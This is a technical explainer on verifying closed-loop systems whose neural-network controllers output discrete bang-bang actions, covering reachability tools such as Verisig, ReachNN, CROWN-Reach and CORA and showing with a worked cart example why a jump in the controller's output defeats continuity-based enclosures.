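# Verifying neural-network controllers with bang-bang outputs

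## Bang-bang neural controllers and the loop they run in

A bang-bang controller outputs only a few fixed, usually extreme, actions and switches abruptly between them. A household thermostat, for example, runs the furnace at full power or not at all. Control theorists showed in the 1950s and 1960s that for many systems such switching is the fastest way to get from one state to another, and reinforcement learning has since produced neural networks that control simulated robots and racing drones in much the same way. Proving that a machine controlled by such a network stays safe requires accounting for every state the machine can reach. Most software for doing this relies on the network's output changing gradually as the state changes, but a bang-bang output changes abruptly.

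### The closed loop

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles), and a differential equation gives the rate at which the state changes:

x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where u is the input that the controller chooses. In a neural-network control system a trained network reads x and supplies u. The usual arrangement is sample-and-hold: the network reads the state once every T seconds (the control period), and its action stays fixed until the next reading.

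Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the write-up of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. A small network sets the acceleration command of a car every 0.1 seconds while the car ahead brakes. The initial set contains every state in which the lead car is between positions 90 and 110, the following car is between 10 and 11, and each speed lies in a band 0.2 wide. From every state in this set, the gap between the cars must stay above a safe distance for five seconds. This is a safety property, which requires the loop to stay out of a set of bad states during a time window. A reach property requires the loop to arrive in a target set. In another competition problem, for example, a wheeled vehicle has ten seconds to get from a small box of starting states into a small box around the origin, nearly at rest and with its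 heading nearly zero.

Under sample-and-hold, the loop has well-defined trajectories even when the controller has only finitely many actions, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) show in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Within each period u is constant, so the plant follows an ordinary differential equation with a fixed input. If f is continuous in time and input, and Lipschitz continuous in the state (f changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in state), the Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives exactly one solution from each sampled state. The solution for each period starts where the previous one ends, so the controller does not need to be continuous. Their model also allows for computing time. A command computed during one period takes effect only in the next, so the state of the loop consists of the plant's state and the command in force.

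The jump makes the solution discontinuous in its starting point. Two sampled states that are very close but on opposite sides of the switching boundary receive different inputs for a whole period and can be well separated by the end of it.

### Proof, simulation and the three verdicts

The reachable set at time t contains every state the loop can be in at t, from any allowed initial state. For a nonlinear plant with a network in the loop, verification tools generally cannot compute this set exactly, so they compute an enclosure, which is a set with a simple description that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the enclosure avoids the bad states over the whole time window, then all of the infinitely many possible trajectories avoid them too. A reach property holds if the entire enclosure lies inside the goal at some moment before the deadline.

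Each simulation follows one starting state, but the initial set contains infinitely many. With a continuous controller, one can argue that runs close enough to a safe run behave much like it, though one still needs a bound on how close they must be. This argument fails where a bang-bang controller's output jumps, because nearby states can receive very different commands. This is why, as Clavière and colleagues point out, falsification, the search for a trajectory that violates the property, can prove a system unsafe but never safe. They also fault an earlier analysis of an aircraft system for checking reachable states only at discrete instants, because it misses whatever happens between them.

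A tool therefore returns one of three verdicts: verified if the enclosure proves the property, falsified if the tool has found a genuine violation, and unknown if the enclosure is too coarse to decide. An ordinary simulation isn't enough to prove a violation, because it rounds its numbers and only approximates the differential equation. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first tries random simulations, and when one of them violates the property, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before reporting a violation. An unknown verdict gives no information about the system itself. Sasaki and colleagues record that on a spacecraft-docking problem in the 2026 competition, CORA's simulated runs looked stable while the enclosure grew very large over time, so the docking controller may be safe.

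### Where the jump comes from

A bang-bang neural controller has two parts: a network N that maps the state to one or more real numbers, and a selection rule g that turns those numbers into one of finitely many actions, so that

u = g(N(x)).

If N has one output, g can be a threshold that applies full power when N(x) ≥ c and turns it off otherwise. The sign rule is a threshold at zero. If N has one output for each action, g is usually argmax, which picks the action with the highest score. With two actions, argmax is equivalent to applying a sign rule to N₁(x) − N₂(x). The switching surface is the set of states at which the controller changes from one action to another. It lies where N(x) = c for a threshold, and where the two highest scores tie for argmax.

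*Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) includes a cart-pole problem in which a network of this kind balances a pole on a cart. The network has four layers, with 24, 48, 12 and 2 neurons. The cart gets a push of +10 if the first output is larger and −10 if the second is larger. The paper doesn't specify a force for an exact tie, so a proof has to define one. The same suite has a two-link pendulum whose network chooses among torques of 1, 0 and −1, and a quadrotor whose network has eight outputs, one for each combination of two permitted values each for pitch, roll and thrust.

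The discontinuity in these controllers comes from the sign rule applied to the network's output N(x), not from the hidden layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which is max(0, z), or tanh. Each of those steps has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the constants of the steps. A change in x therefore changes N(x) by at most a constant multiple of that change. The sign rule has no Lipschitz constant, because it maps the inputs ε and −ε, which differ by 2ε, to outputs that differ by 2, and the ratio 1/ε grows without limit as ε shrinks. Retraining does not help, because a continuous function from a connected region into a finite set of actions must be constant, so any controller that uses two of its actions within such a region jumps somewhere in it.

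A kink and a steep slope are both milder than the jump in the sign function. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1, but its output never changes faster than its input, and verification tools handle it well. A steep slope is more awkward. The function tanh(kz) climbs from −0.9 to 0.9 over an interval of length 2.94/k, or about 0.03 for k = 100, but it is still continuous, with Lipschitz constant k. How useful a constant of 100 or 10,000 is to a tool is a practical question, whereas the sign function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Saturation by itself is harmless, since the slope of tanh at output a is 1 − a², which is 0.19 at a = 0.9 and 0.02 at a = 0.99. The difficulty comes from the steep transition between the saturated stretches.

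### Where such controllers come from

The oldest source is optimal control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out the derivation for a plant s' = f(s) + g(s)a (g is here part of the plant, not the selection rule), with one action a between −1 and 1 and the aim of collecting as much reward r(s) as possible, less an action cost c(a). By Pontryagin's maximum principle, an optimal action must at every moment maximise the Hamiltonian

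H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a),

where the vector p, the costate, can be thought of as the future value of a small change in the state now. Suppose actions cost nothing. Then a enters H only through the term (p·g(s))a, which is a straight line in a, and a straight line over an interval has its maximum at an end. The optimum is +1 where p·g(s) is positive and −1 where it is negative. With a cost of |a| a third action appears: zero is best as long as p·g(s) lies between −1 and 1, and the pattern becomes bang-off-bang. A cost of a² bends the line into a parabola whose peak, at half of p·g(s), often lies inside the interval, and the reason for extreme actions is gone.

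This argument has gaps. Where p·g(s) stays at zero over an interval of time (a singular arc), the principle does not determine the action, and an optimal bang-bang solution may then need infinitely many switches in a finite time (chattering). Controllable linear plants with constant coefficients have no singular arcs. The derivation also assumes continuous time. With a control period, it needs a convex set of actions, and {−1, 1} is not convex, so Seyde and colleagues rely on the periods being short enough for the continuous case to be a good approximation. The approximation is not always good enough. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a quadrotor on the centreline of a narrow gate that may flip repeatedly between minimum and maximum thrust. Its remedy is to add the midpoint as a third candidate. An argmax over a value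 network still chooses the action, so the controller still jumps, though sometimes by only half the range.

Reinforcement learning with discrete actions leads to the same structure without any optimality theorem. In Q-learning, the network estimates the total future reward that would follow each available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate (the argmax). To use this on a continuous actuator, one divides its range into bins. With n bins on each of d actuators there are nᵈ joint actions, too many to score when d is large. Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, describe the usual solution, which is to give each actuator its own scores and its own argmax. Twelve actuators with two bins each then need 24 scores instead of 4,096. Their own method uses up to nine bins per actuator, which allows finer control but still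 takes an argmax over a finite set.

Two extreme values are often enough for control. Seyde and colleagues took four reinforcement-learning algorithms that normally draw actions from a Gaussian distribution and replaced the Gaussian with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin toss between minimum and maximum. The coin-toss policies generally did about as well on simulated locomotion and balancing tasks. The ordinary Gaussian policies could choose any value in the range, but they also kept settling on the extremes. To test whether better exploration alone explained the results, the group trained coin-toss policies to imitate finished Gaussian ones, and these performed well on every task tried except the humanoid. Five years later, the result has held up reasonably well. Nooranbakht and colleagues compared methods on eight tasks, and a bang-bang policy had the highest mean return on both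 walking-robot tasks (738 against 713 for their own method on the faster one), though it trailed clearly on several others.

The maximum principle offers one explanation, since six of the eight tasks in the 2021 study have no penalty on actions. Later work suggests that extreme outputs depend as much on the training method as on the task. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained to control a simulated leg with 80 muscles executed 89% of its commands within 5% of a bound. Randomness in the policy was not the main reason, since the figure was still 84% with the variance set to zero. Many algorithms give a policy a bonus for randomness, which can be measured before or after the action is squeezed into its bounds. When only this bonus was changed and the task stayed the same, 71% of commands ended up near a bound with randomness measured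 before squeezing, 19% with it measured after, and 30% with no bonus. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a humanoid maze task on which one training method put 0.7% of action components beyond 0.95 in magnitude and another put 92% there.

For verification, these Gaussian policies belong in a different class from argmax controllers, even when their actions look similar on a plot. Run without randomness, such a policy passes the output of a continuous network through tanh or clipping, so its output can have a steep slope or a kink but not a jump. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) gives an example in which a cart must come to rest at the origin in minimum time. The optimal control is full thrust one way, then full thrust the other way. A tanh policy trained with a standard algorithm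 took 31.6 time steps on average, against 30.3 for the best bang-bang reference, although only 32% of its actions exceeded 0.9 in magnitude. When Shamass changed the training to push actions towards the bounds, 99% of them got there, but the cart almost never came to rest at the origin because the policy had not learned when to switch. This is only one small task, but it shows that a controller can be near-optimal on a bang-bang problem without a jump in its output.

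Engineers also have hardware reasons to avoid jumps. *SkyDreamer* (2025), on drone racing, reports that policies often converged to running motors either fully on or fully off, which works in simulation but overheats or even burns real motors. The standard remedy is to penalise large actions, but this can backfire during training. On tasks where reward is rare, Seyde and colleagues saw penalised Gaussian policies stop exploring and receive no reward, while the bang-bang policy, which has no low-penalty action to fall back on, solved the tasks. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts training with two bins per actuator and refines to nine as learning stalls, which makes the control smoother but still discontinuous.

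Advisory systems are discrete by design because a pilot or autopilot has to follow one instruction from a short list. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Clavière and colleagues model these as turn rates of 0, ±1.5 and ±3 degrees per second, updated every second. The original design looks up the advisory in tables of over 2 GB, too large for older avionics, and a proposed replacement compresses them into 45 ReLU networks totalling about 3 MB. The previous advisory helps select which network runs next, so the controller has memory. VerticalCAS, a related system that advises on climbing and descending, works similarly and picks its advisory by argmax. The networks became a popular test case for verification research, but Bak and Tran (2022) object in *Neural Network Compression of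 ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most of that research checks properties of the networks in isolation, even though whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole loop.

Finally, some actuators, such as relays and simple valves, can only be open or shut, so any controller that drives one, neural or not, must end in a threshold.

### The running example

The running example is a double integrator, the same kind of cart that Shamass used, with position x1, velocity x2 and acceleration u:

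x1' = x2,
x2' = u.

The network is N(x) = x1 + x2, a single linear neuron with both weights equal to 1, and the selection rule is

u = −1 if N(x) ≥ 0, and u = +1 otherwise.

The cart accelerates at full strength to the left when position plus velocity is zero or more, and at full strength to the right when it is negative. The switching surface is the line x1 + x2 = 0, and states on the line get −1. This controller has the same form as the time-optimal controller, whose switching surface is the curve x1 + x2|x2|/2 = 0, but is easier to work with by hand. The plant is linear and the network is well-behaved, so any trouble a continuity-based tool has with this loop must come from the comparison with zero.

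## How reachability tools enclose a continuous controller

Without the comparison with zero, the running example is an ordinary continuous loop. The cart and the neuron N(x) = x1 + x2 stay the same, but the action is now

u = −(x1 + x2)

instead of −1 or +1. Researchers designed most reachability tools for loops of this kind, and this one is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the control period is one second and that the initial set is a box, with x1 between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.

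### One control period

Most of the tools repeat the same cycle, which *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) sets out as a short algorithm. At the start of a period, the tool has an enclosure X of the current states. It first computes a set U that contains the network's output for every state in X. It then encloses the solutions of x' = f(x, u) for every starting state in X and every constant input in U. This second enclosure is a chain of sets called flowpipes, each covering a short stretch of time, so it also contains the states between two samples. The last flowpipe, evaluated at the end of the period, becomes X for the next period. If neither step leaves anything out, the union of all the flowpipes contains every state the loop can reach up to the time horizon.

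Good methods for the second step existed before anyone applied them to neural networks. A common one uses Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial p plus an interval I, and it encloses a function on some domain if the function's value always lies in p(x) + I. To enclose the plant's motion, the tool proposes a polynomial in time and starting state, adds a trial interval, and substitutes the sum into the right-hand side of

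x(t) = x(0) + ∫ f(x(τ), u) dτ.

If the result lies inside the trial enclosure, that enclosure contains the true solution. Otherwise the tool widens the interval or takes a shorter time step. The new problem was the first step, bounding the network. The methods differ mainly in how they solve it.

### What a bare interval loses

The simplest choice for U is an interval from the smallest output to the largest. On the initial box, x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so u lies between −1.2 and −0.8. These bounds are exact, but they lead to a poor enclosure.

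In one second, a constant input u takes the cart from (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2 + u/2, x2 + u). If the tool uses only the interval for u, it bounds the new position between 0.2 and 0.8 and the new velocity between −1.3 and −0.7. In the actual loop, u = −(x1 + x2), so the new position is (x1 + x2)/2, between 0.4 and 0.6, and the new velocity is −x1, between −1.1 and −0.9. The interval bounds are wider because they include a cart that starts furthest to the right, moves right and gets the weakest push to the left, when the network would actually give that cart the strongest push.

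Each side of the box is now three times as long. Every later period starts from the enlarged box and triples its sides again, so after five seconds the enclosure extends 24.3 on either side of its centre in both coordinates. By then the true reachable set has shrunk to within 0.03 of its centre. The loop is stable, and all of the growth comes from discarding the link between each state and its action.

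Huang and colleagues show the same effect with a trained network. Their plant is x1' = x2, x2' = u·x2² − x1, and the network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons with both ReLU and tanh activations. With output intervals, the enclosure grew uncontrollably within 25 control steps. With their own method, it stayed tight enough to prove that the loop reaches its goal set after 35 steps.

The remedy is to describe the action as a function of the state. For the cart, one can write the initial box with two symbols s1 and s2, each between −1 and 1:

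x1 = 1 + 0.1 s1,
x2 = 0.1 s2.

The action is then u = −1 − 0.1 s1 − 0.1 s2, and the state after one second is

x1 = 0.5 + 0.05 s1 + 0.05 s2,
x2 = −1 − 0.1 s1.

This is exact. A set in this form, with a centre and a fixed coefficient for each symbol, is a zonotope. If the form also includes products and powers of the symbols, the set is a polynomial zonotope. A Taylor model also consists of a polynomial in such symbols, plus an error interval.

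The symbols also preserve the relation between position and velocity. If a tool kept the link between state and action but drew a new box around the states every second, the box for the cart would stay at its original size forever, even though the true set shrinks. This kind of loss is usually called the wrapping effect.

A real network is not linear, so the best a tool can do is write u as a polynomial in the state plus an error of at most ε. The polynomial preserves u's dependence on the state, but the error is again only an interval, and it compounds from period to period as before unless the tool gives it its own symbol. Keeping ε small is therefore very important.

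### The sigmoid as a differential equation

Verisig, one of the first tools for these loops, turns the network into something that older tools could already analyse. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, use the fact that the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has derivative σ(1 − σ). For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = x g(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2,

and the value of g at t = 1 is σ(x). With x = 2, for instance, g starts at 0.5, rises at a rate of 0.5 at first and then more slowly, and reaches σ(2) ≈ 0.88 at t = 1. Any tool that encloses solutions of differential equations can therefore enclose a sigmoid. For tanh, the corresponding equation is dg/dt = x(1 − g²), starting from 0.

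The whole network becomes a hybrid automaton, a model with several modes, each with its own differential equation, and conditions (guards) for moving between them. It has one mode for each layer and an extra one at the start. Each neuron has two variables. One holds its weighted input, which stays constant during the mode, and the other follows the equation for g. When an artificial clock reaches 1, the automaton moves to the next mode, computes the next layer's weighted inputs from the values of g just reached, and resets the clock to 0 and every g to 1/2. The last mode gives u.

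After this translation, the values of u that the automaton can reach are exactly the network's outputs, so any over-approximation comes from the tool that analyses the automaton. Ivanov and colleagues joined the automaton to a model of the plant and ran the combination in Flow*, a Taylor-model tool for hybrid systems. In their tests, the time needed to bound a network's outputs grew linearly with the number of layers, while the time for a competing method based on integer programming grew exponentially.

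Verisig requires the activation function to solve a simple differential equation. Sigmoid and tanh do, but ReLU does not, because it has no derivative at zero. Discrete outputs need extra treatment. For a quadrotor whose network had discrete outputs, Ivanov and colleagues had to enumerate the possible sequences of actions.

Ivanov and colleagues' continuous test case was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gather speed for the other. The reward penalises large actions to discourage a bang-bang strategy. Even so, the network's actions differed so much across the range of starting positions, −0.6 to −0.4, that they split the range into 13 pieces. On 12 of them, they proved that the car reaches its goal with a reward of at least 90. Each proof took roughly 8 to 24 minutes. The proof failed on the remaining piece because a car that starts at −0.6 earns a reward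 of only 88.

### Polynomials with a Lipschitz error bound

ReachNN, the method of Huang and colleagues, needs no particular activation function. It requires a Lipschitz constant L for the network, and it approximates the network with Bernstein polynomials. For a function f of one variable on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d,

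where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The method evaluates f at d + 1 evenly spaced points and blends the values with fixed weights. It takes no derivatives, so the kinks of ReLU cause no trouble. With several inputs the points form a grid, and the method rescales the box of states to fit.

Suppose that the box has m sides of lengths w₁, …, wₘ and the polynomial has degree dⱼ in the j-th input. Then the polynomial differs from the network by at most

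ε = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · max wⱼ.

The error bound is proportional to L and to the longest side of the box. It falls slowly as the degree rises, halving only when the degree quadruples.

ReachNN computes the Lipschitz constant L by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a layer with weight matrix W, this constant is at most ‖W‖ if the activation is tanh or ReLU, and at most ‖W‖/4 if it is sigmoid. ReachNN tightens these bounds by first working out which inputs each layer can receive on the current box, so a layer of saturated sigmoid or tanh neurons contributes a smaller constant.

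Huang and colleagues found the formula too pessimistic in practice, so they added a second bound based on sampling. They cut the box into cells, compare polynomial and network at the centre of each cell, and take

ε = L · (diagonal of a cell) + (largest difference at any centre).

Inside a cell, the network's output differs from its value at the centre by at most L times half the diagonal. The polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant, so the same limit applies to it, and the two limits add up to the first term of the bound. As the cells shrink, this term goes to zero and the bound converges to the true error.

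The approximation error is often far smaller than the bound the method can prove. On one box with sides of 0.2, dense sampling showed errors of around 10⁻¹² for a ReLU network, which was probably linear on that box, and 10⁻⁴ for sigmoid and tanh networks. The bounds ReachNN used to verify the same benchmark were between 0.009 and 0.02. Sampling is also slow. On one ReLU benchmark, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds, while Sherlock, an older tool that handles only ReLU networks, took 41.

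A large Lipschitz constant makes the enclosure looser. Huang and colleagues tested a cart-pole system controlled by a ReLU network with a computed constant of 874.5. By the tenth of 25 control steps, the error bound was too large to be useful. They then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, which reduced the computed constant to 14.7. The second network controlled the system comparably well, and its enclosure was much tighter.

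A larger constant greatly increases the number of cells the sampling formula requires. The initial box in this example is four-dimensional, with sides of length 0.05. To bring the formula's first term down to 0.1, the second network needs 15 cells along each side, or about 50,000 in all, while the first needs 875 along each side, or nearly 600 billion in all. Both constants are upper bounds, so the first network may be less steep than 874.5 suggests, but ReachNN can only use a constant it can prove.

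### Bounding one neuron at a time

Today's tools mostly work with individual activation functions and do not need a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If a ReLU neuron's input z lies between −r and r, its output lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + r/2, which form a linear relaxation with a gap of r/2. If the input range does not contain zero, ReLU is linear on it and there is no gap. For tanh, the gap on a short range shrinks even faster, roughly with the square of the range's length.

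Of the four tools in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on, three keep the sample-and-hold arrangement. (The fourth, immrax, lets the network act continuously.) CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, extends a well-known family of verifiers for networks in isolation. It combines the relaxations of all the neurons into two linear functions of the network's input, so that

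A·x + b ≤ N(x) ≤ A'·x + b'

for every x in the current set. The tool encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models, using Flow* as a library. It then inserts the Taylor model of the state into the two linear bounds, which makes the action a function of the initial state as well. To tighten the result, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel, with the network calculations on a graphics processor if one is available.

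JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it passes zonotopes through the network. A layer's weight matrix maps a zonotope to another zonotope exactly. At a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −r and r, the tool can replace the ReLU with the line z/2 + r/4 and add a new symbol of size r/4 to cover the error. The tool has to convert between Taylor models and zonotopes in every period, and a zonotope can only approximate a curved set. The loss need not be large, because a first-order polynomial with an error interval is already a zonotope, and the JuliaReach team truncated the Taylor polynomials at first order in the space variables in every competition run whose settings they list.

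CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets. For ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, it computes an enclosure of the output one layer at a time, and it can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons when the enclosure is too loose. It then passes the sets of possible actions to its existing methods for linear and nonlinear plants.

None of the three multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants as ReachNN does, but they still rely on continuity. As a neuron's input range shrinks, its output range must shrink too, or the gap in the relaxation would not close.

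### Optimising over the whole loop

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a tool that treats the state at a chosen time as a function φ of the initial state and searches for the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, instead of computing an enclosure period by period. The network and the plant can be black boxes, as long as φ is Lipschitz continuous.

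Zhang and colleagues prove that it is whenever the plant and the network are. Let the plant have Lipschitz constants Lₓ in the state and Lᵤ in the input, let the network have constant Lₙ, and let the control period be T. Over one period, the distance between two trajectories grows at most by the factor

(1 + Lᵤ Lₙ T) · e^(Lₓ T).

The first part accounts for the difference between the two actions, and the exponential accounts for how the plant itself can drive trajectories apart. Multiplying the factors for successive periods gives a constant for the whole run.

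That constant is finite but can be far too large. For the cart, Lₓ and Lᵤ are 1 and Lₙ is √2, so the factor is about 6.6 per period and about 12,000 after five periods. The loop actually brings trajectories together, and the true constant after five periods is about 0.2.

DeepNNC therefore estimates the constant from simulations. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring samples and multiplies it by a safety factor greater than 1. With one uncertain initial coordinate, the search then works as follows. Suppose that two neighbouring samples a and b have values φ(a) and φ(b), and that l is the local Lipschitz constant. Between them φ cannot fall below

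R = (φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − l·(b − a)/2,

which is the height at which a line falling from a with slope l meets a line falling from b with the same steepness. The tool puts its next sample in the interval with the lowest R, and it stops when the lowest R is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value found. With several coordinates it nests one search inside another, which becomes expensive as their number grows.

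Because each simulation starts from the initial set, enclosure error does not build up over time. On one benchmark with a sigmoid network, DeepNNC's reachable set had about a quarter of the area of the set computed by Verisig 2.0, a later version of Verisig, and about a tenth of the area of the set computed by an updated ReachNN. DeepNNC's set was still about twice as large as the region covered by 1,000 simulations. Zhang and colleagues also report that DeepNNC was much faster than the other tools, on average 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0.

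The comparison is somewhat uneven because DeepNNC gives a weaker guarantee. Its soundness proof assumes that the Lipschitz constant is correct, but the tool only estimates it. If φ has a steep section between two samples, the estimate can be too low, and the computed set can then miss states that the loop reaches. The tool also searches only at individual moments, not over the time between them.

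### Why splitting works

When an enclosure is too coarse, the usual response is to split the initial set into smaller cells and analyse each one separately. This works because the network N is Lipschitz continuous. If its Lipschitz constant is L, its output anywhere in a cell of radius r around a centre c is within L·r of N(c). Halving the radius halves this uncertainty, which shrinks to zero as r does.

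The same holds for the closed loop. If K is its Lipschitz constant at time t, every trajectory that starts in the cell is, at that time, within K·r of the one that started at the centre. Small cells therefore have small reachable sets. The tool's own errors must shrink too, which may also require shorter time steps or higher-order polynomials for the plant. If they do, and the property holds with some margin, the tool will prove it after enough splitting.

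Splitting the initial box into cells makes even plain interval arithmetic precise enough, but it can take many cells. In the cart example, each cell grows by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 in five seconds. Cutting each side of the initial box into 243 parts keeps every final box within 0.1 of its centre, but produces 59,049 cells. The symbolic calculation gives a tighter enclosure with a single cell.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain coordinates, so tools split only where it helps most. For a quadrotor with six uncertain initial coordinates, CROWN-Reach split four of them to get 1,024 cells, and the proof took almost an hour.

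The number of pieces a proof needs depends heavily on the network. In one competition problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle, and there are two networks of the same size to verify. The problem's designers trained one in the standard way and the other on whole sets of states, to make it less sensitive to small changes. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one. CORA took 412 seconds for the standard network, with repeated splitting, and about 2 seconds for the set-trained one.

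Frequent sampling can also make a proof harder. A cart-pole problem in the same competition has a control period of 0.02 seconds and runs for 10 seconds, so a tool has to bound the network's output 500 times, and each bound can add some error. Sasaki and colleagues suggest this as a reason most tools failed on the problem. CORA succeeded only after its team reduced the initial set to 40% of its original width in every coordinate.

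A steep but continuous controller requires small cells only where it is steep. If the cart's action were −tanh(k(x1 + x2)), a cell far from the line x1 + x2 = 0 could be large, because the action hardly changes there. Cells near the line would have to be small compared with 1/k, which for k = 100 takes a lot of computation but is possible. With the sign rule, shrinking the cells that the line passes through doesn't help, because the action still jumps from one extreme to the other inside them.

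## What a jump does to the enclosure

In a cell that the switching surface crosses, a tool can still describe the action as a continuous function of the state plus an error interval, but neither a better function nor a smaller cell can shrink that interval below a minimum width.

### Half the jump

If a controller outputs −1 at some states in a connected set X (one that is all in one piece) and +1 at the rest, then any continuous function p on X differs from the controller's output by at least 1 at some state in X. If the difference were always less than 1, p would be negative wherever the output is −1 and positive wherever it is +1. A continuous function that takes both signs on a connected set must be zero somewhere, and where p is zero it differs from the output by exactly 1, which is a contradiction.

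For two actions that differ by J, the same argument with their midpoint in place of zero gives an error of at least J/2. If more than two actions occur in X, J is the largest gap between one of them and the next higher one. The five ACAS Xu turn rates are 1.5 degrees per second apart, so the error is at least 0.75 degrees per second in a cell where all five occur. It is at least 3 degrees per second in a cell where only strong left and strong right turns occur.

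The bound does not depend on the size of X or the complexity of p. The constant midpoint achieves it, so on a cell that the surface crosses, a polynomial of degree 20 cannot have a smaller worst-case error than this constant. With a Lipschitz continuous network, by contrast, even a constant becomes accurate once the cell is small enough. The bound is a special case of the theorem that the distance from a bounded function to the nearest continuous one is half the function's oscillation. The oscillation is the largest spread of values that remains in arbitrarily small neighborhoods of some point.

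ReachNN's Bernstein polynomials are subject to this limit. On an interval from −r to r with the jump in the middle, a Bernstein polynomial of odd degree is zero at the jump, by symmetry, so its error is 1 at degree 3 and still 1 at degree 3,001. Both error bounds that Huang and colleagues derive depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is infinite when the output jumps, so neither bound is finite. Sampling alone can't replace these bounds, because the error is largest right beside the jump, where a sample may never fall.

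DeepNNC estimates its Lipschitz constant from simulations, so it would produce a number even for a discontinuous loop. In the running example with a period of 0.1 seconds, a cart that starts at rest has a velocity of −0.1 after one period if it started at or to the right of zero, and +0.1 if it started to the left. Two samples on opposite sides of zero, a distance d apart, therefore give a slope of 0.2/d, which grows without limit as the search closes in on the jump. With a safety factor of 1.5, the search's lower bound between these samples is at most −0.15, although the true minimum is −0.1. The search therefore never ends if the tolerance is below 0.05.

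The search can also miss a thin strip of states where the controller takes a different action, just as it can miss a steep section of a continuous loop. Neither failure contradicts Zhang and colleagues, who assume that the loop is Lipschitz continuous.

### Bounding a step soundly

A step function is easy to bound soundly. Let sign(z) be 1 for z ≥ 0 and −1 for z < 0, so that the controller in the running example is u = −sign(N(x)). A tool that replaces the sign with the whole interval from −1 to 1 never misses a trajectory. A linear relaxation can give somewhat tighter bounds.

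Suppose that z = N(x) lies between l and h on the current cell. If l ≥ 0 or h < 0, the sign is constant and there is no error at all. If l is negative and h positive, the graph of the sign function has two horizontal pieces, one at height −1 from l to 0 and one at height 1 from 0 to h. The line through (l, −1) and (0, 1) lies on or above both pieces, and the line through (0, −1) and (h, 1) lies on or below both:

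2z/h − 1 ≤ sign(z) ≤ 1 − 2z/l.

These lines and the limits −1 and 1 form a trapezoid. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Amir, Wu and colleagues use it for networks whose hidden neurons output only −1 or 1, and point out that it is the smallest convex polygon that contains the graph. The trapezoid's area is h − l, half that of the rectangle between −1 and 1.

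The trapezoid keeps part of the relationship between input and output. In an example from Amir and colleagues, a network adds sign(3x + 1) and sign(2 − 4x) for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2 for the sum, and a linear program with the two trapezoids gives −8/9. The true minimum is 0, because no x makes both terms negative.

A step can even be treated exactly, at the price of an integer variable. Let δ be 0 or 1, and require

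sign(z) = 2δ − 1,
l(1 − δ) ≤ z ≤ hδ.

With δ = 1, z must be at least 0 and the output is 1. With δ = 0, z must be at most 0 and the output is −1. At z = 0 both outputs are allowed, which adds a behaviour but never removes one. If δ may also take values between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the trapezoid. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) and *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) both encode networks of sign neurons with linear constraints and integer variables.

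Amir and colleagues get exact answers by case splitting instead, in an extension of the network verifier Marabou. When the solver can't settle a query any other way, it picks a sign neuron and checks the negative and positive cases separately, giving priority to neurons whose input ranges are roughly centered on zero. On a digit-recognition network with 170 sign neurons, this strategy solved 458 of 500 queries within 5,000 seconds each, while Marabou's default of halving the input region solved only 218. The solver did slightly better overall without the linear programs that use the trapezoids.

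A step is a fairly ordinary difficulty when verifying a network in isolation, but most tools for control loops have not supported it. Zhang and colleagues list the activation functions that seven such tools accept. Six accept only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, or some of these. The seventh, DeepNNC, accepts any Lipschitz continuous activation function.

Even if these tools used the trapezoid, splitting would not work as it does for continuous networks. Any sound upper line must be at least 1 at z = 0, because sign(0) = 1, and any sound lower line must be at most −1 there, because the sign is −1 immediately to the left. The lines are therefore at least 2 apart at zero, whatever l and h are. Halving the cell narrows the trapezoid but leaves its height unchanged, whereas the gap for a ReLU neuron shrinks with its input range.

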